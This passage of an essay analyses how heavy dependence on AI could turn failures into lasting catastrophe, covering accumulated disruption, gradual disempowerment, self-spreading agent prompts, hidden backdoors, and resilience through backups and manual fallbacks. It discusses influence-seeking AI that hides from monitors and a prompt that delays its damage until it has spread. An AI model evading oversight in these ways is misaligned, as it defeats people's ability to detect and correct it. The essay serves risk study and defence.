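If people repair half the damage each time, the damage levels off at 10 percentage points. If they repair a tenth, it approaches 50, and if they repair a twentieth, it approaches 100, leaving almost nothing. A steady series of small disruptions therefore doesn't lead to collapse unless repair is very slow or slows as the damage grows. Kasirzadeh expects society's capacity to correct itself to decline, and the argument depends mostly on that expectation.

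Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes that step, objecting that Kasirzadeh uses only feedback that makes the risks worse and leaves out people who organise, protest, pass laws or refuse to use the technology. The criticism goes a little too far, because her diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and she mentions feedback that holds back an escalating process until it reaches a threshold. But her story contains no successful organised opposition, and there is little historical reason to expect people to put up with so much harm so quietly. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden social upheaval, even before the technology arrives, and he doesn't think resistance makes the future safe.

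Another objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a disruption can spread, but supply chains and governments survived it, so it is weak evidence that such a disruption would be permanent.

### Loss of influence without a breakdown

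The last of these arguments does not require anything to break. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so companies have to consider what people want. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content.

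If AI does most of the work, these incentives weaken. Companies that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, and companies could use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, becoming richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose control over its future in this way. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

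This scenario involves no hidden failure, because each company and each AI system may be doing what its owner wants. Growth could make the change harder to see, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might notice it and still be unable to stop it. Jedlička's objection applies here too, and answering it matters more to this argument because disempowerment would take years, leaving people time to resist. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic pressure would also act on the institutions people use to resist. Neither side has a measurement that would settle this.

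| Argument | What has to stay hidden | Why people can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow: normal accidents | How several failures interact, until the accident has spread | Depends on what the system can destroy |
| Christiano: correlated failure | What influence-seeking systems are trying to achieve | They can't remove the systems afterwards |
| Kasirzadeh: accumulated disruption | How little resilience society has left | Institutions are too weak to repair the damage |
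| Kulveit and colleagues: disempowerment | Nothing | They have lost the power to change course |

None of the four describes a dormant fault or a self-copying process that monitors miss until it kills millions of people. Christiano comes closest, but the systems he describes hide on purpose. The arguments mainly help explain why a society that depended heavily on AI might recover badly from a failure, whatever its cause.

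### Whether a harmful process stops itself

A process that damages its host tends to attract attention or destroy its own means of spreading. Suppose an infected agent passes a prompt to an average of 0.5 others a day for three days, giving a reproduction number (R) of 1.5. If the prompt also makes the agent fail visibly, and staff shut the agent down after a day, R drops to 0.5 and the outbreak ends. A prompt that starts deleting files at once will therefore usually infect fewer agents than one that only adds a harmless sentence.

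A prompt or program can get around this limit by spreading without doing anything else, then causing damage once it has reached most of the network. An attacker can set a date for the damage, but an accidental fault needs something else to trigger every copy at the same time, such as a date the software can't handle. Many older programs store the time as the number of seconds since 1970 in a format that runs out on 19 January 2038. Engineers have known about that date for decades, so they have had time to prepare for it, which they wouldn't have with a fault whose trigger nobody knows.

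Perrow applied a similar objection to nuclear weapons. According to Collins, he thought launch systems were so prone to failure that too few parts would work at once to cause an accidental war. This is somewhat reassuring about disasters that require many things to work, but not about those that happen when a service people depend on, such as a water supply, stops.

### Diversity, restarts and self-repair

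Networks also differ from one another, so a single fault rarely reaches all of them. The CrowdStrike update affected less than 1 percent of Windows machines, but the disruption was greater than that share suggests because the customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals. A variety of AI products also gives less protection if many of them run on the same few models, or on models that make the same mistakes.

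If a fault reaches a whole network, engineers can normally switch it off and restart it from a saved copy. This removes any fault that exists only in running programs or their memory, but not one that is also in the saved copy, as with a compiler that restores its own backdoor. Systems can also need each other to start. Most power stations need electricity to start up, so grid operators keep some that can start on their own. If a grid depended on AI to run, and the AI's data centres needed power from that grid, someone would have to maintain a way to run the grid without AI long enough to restart both.

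A sufficiently capable AI might find and repair its own faults, as Turchin and Denkenberger suggested. Simpler tools such as Aegis and TrainCheck already find some faults in chips and training software, and more capable models will probably find more.

However, the repairer can share the fault, just as a monitor can. Christiano raises a harder problem. "Immune systems", his term for efforts to suppress influence-seeking behaviour, work only while they understand more than the systems they are meant to control, and if they are AI systems themselves, the same pressures act on them. This problem applies to systems that try to avoid detection. Accidental faults, such as a defective chip or a misplaced decimal point, don't adapt to better inspection, so self-repair is a good defence against them but a much weaker one against deliberate evasion.

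### What would make a similar outage catastrophic

The CrowdStrike outage would have been far worse if technicians could not have repaired each machine by deleting one file. If a faulty update had instead slowly altered hospital records, bank balances and engineering data, a company that kept each backup for 30 days would still have had clean copies if it found the corruption after two weeks. After 60 days, every backup would have contained the corruption, and the delay in detecting it would have made a repairable failure permanent. A company can prevent this cheaply by keeping a few old backups for years, although it would still have to reconstruct everything that happened since the last clean one.

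AI control of physical systems would make a larger difference. According to a review in American Scientist, Perrow's later book *The Next Catastrophe* argues that the United States is vulnerable partly because it concentrates energy, as in dams and stores of explosive or toxic substances, and concentrates people near them. Wrong text can't release that energy unless someone or something acts on it. A fault in agents that open floodgates could kill people within minutes, before anyone could investigate. Simple mechanical limits would still help, since a relief valve works the same way whatever the software has calculated.

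The harm from an outage also depends on whether people can still do the work by hand. Suppose that agents process 10,000 medical supply orders a day and that one person can process 50. Replacing the agents would take 200 people. If the company has kept only 20, it can process 1,000 orders a day, and after five days 45,000 are waiting. If the agents can handle 12,000 a day when they return, clearing the backlog takes more than three weeks, because new orders keep arriving. The same outage would have caused little delay when the company still had its old staff.

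Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", which could cause such a shortage even where AI does not yet do the work. Once people expect a job to be automated, fewer train for it and companies invest less in teaching it. This could leave a country short of skilled operators while its AI systems are new and least reliable.

Stocks of essential supplies determine how long a failure can last before people die. A hospital with four days of oxygen can survive a three-day failure of its supplier, but not a two-week one. A catastrophe would require failures that outlast the stocks of food, water, fuel or medicine in many places at once, so that no region could help another. A fault in a model shared by many services could cause such failures, but only if those services could not run without the model.

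It is uncertain how many critical services are in that position. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They warned that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and advised operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions. The principles show that governments take the problem seriously, but they don't measure how much critical services depend on AI. Surveys of how many companies use AI don't measure this either, because they can count a water company that uses a model to draft reports the same way as one that lets agents set the chlorine dose, although only the second company's use of AI could poison people.

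The most useful measure is how long a service could continue if all its AI stopped at once. An operator can test this by switching the AI off for a day, under supervision, and having staff run the service by hand. Because the manual fallback is almost never used, it can fail without anyone noticing, for example when the last person who knows the procedure retires.
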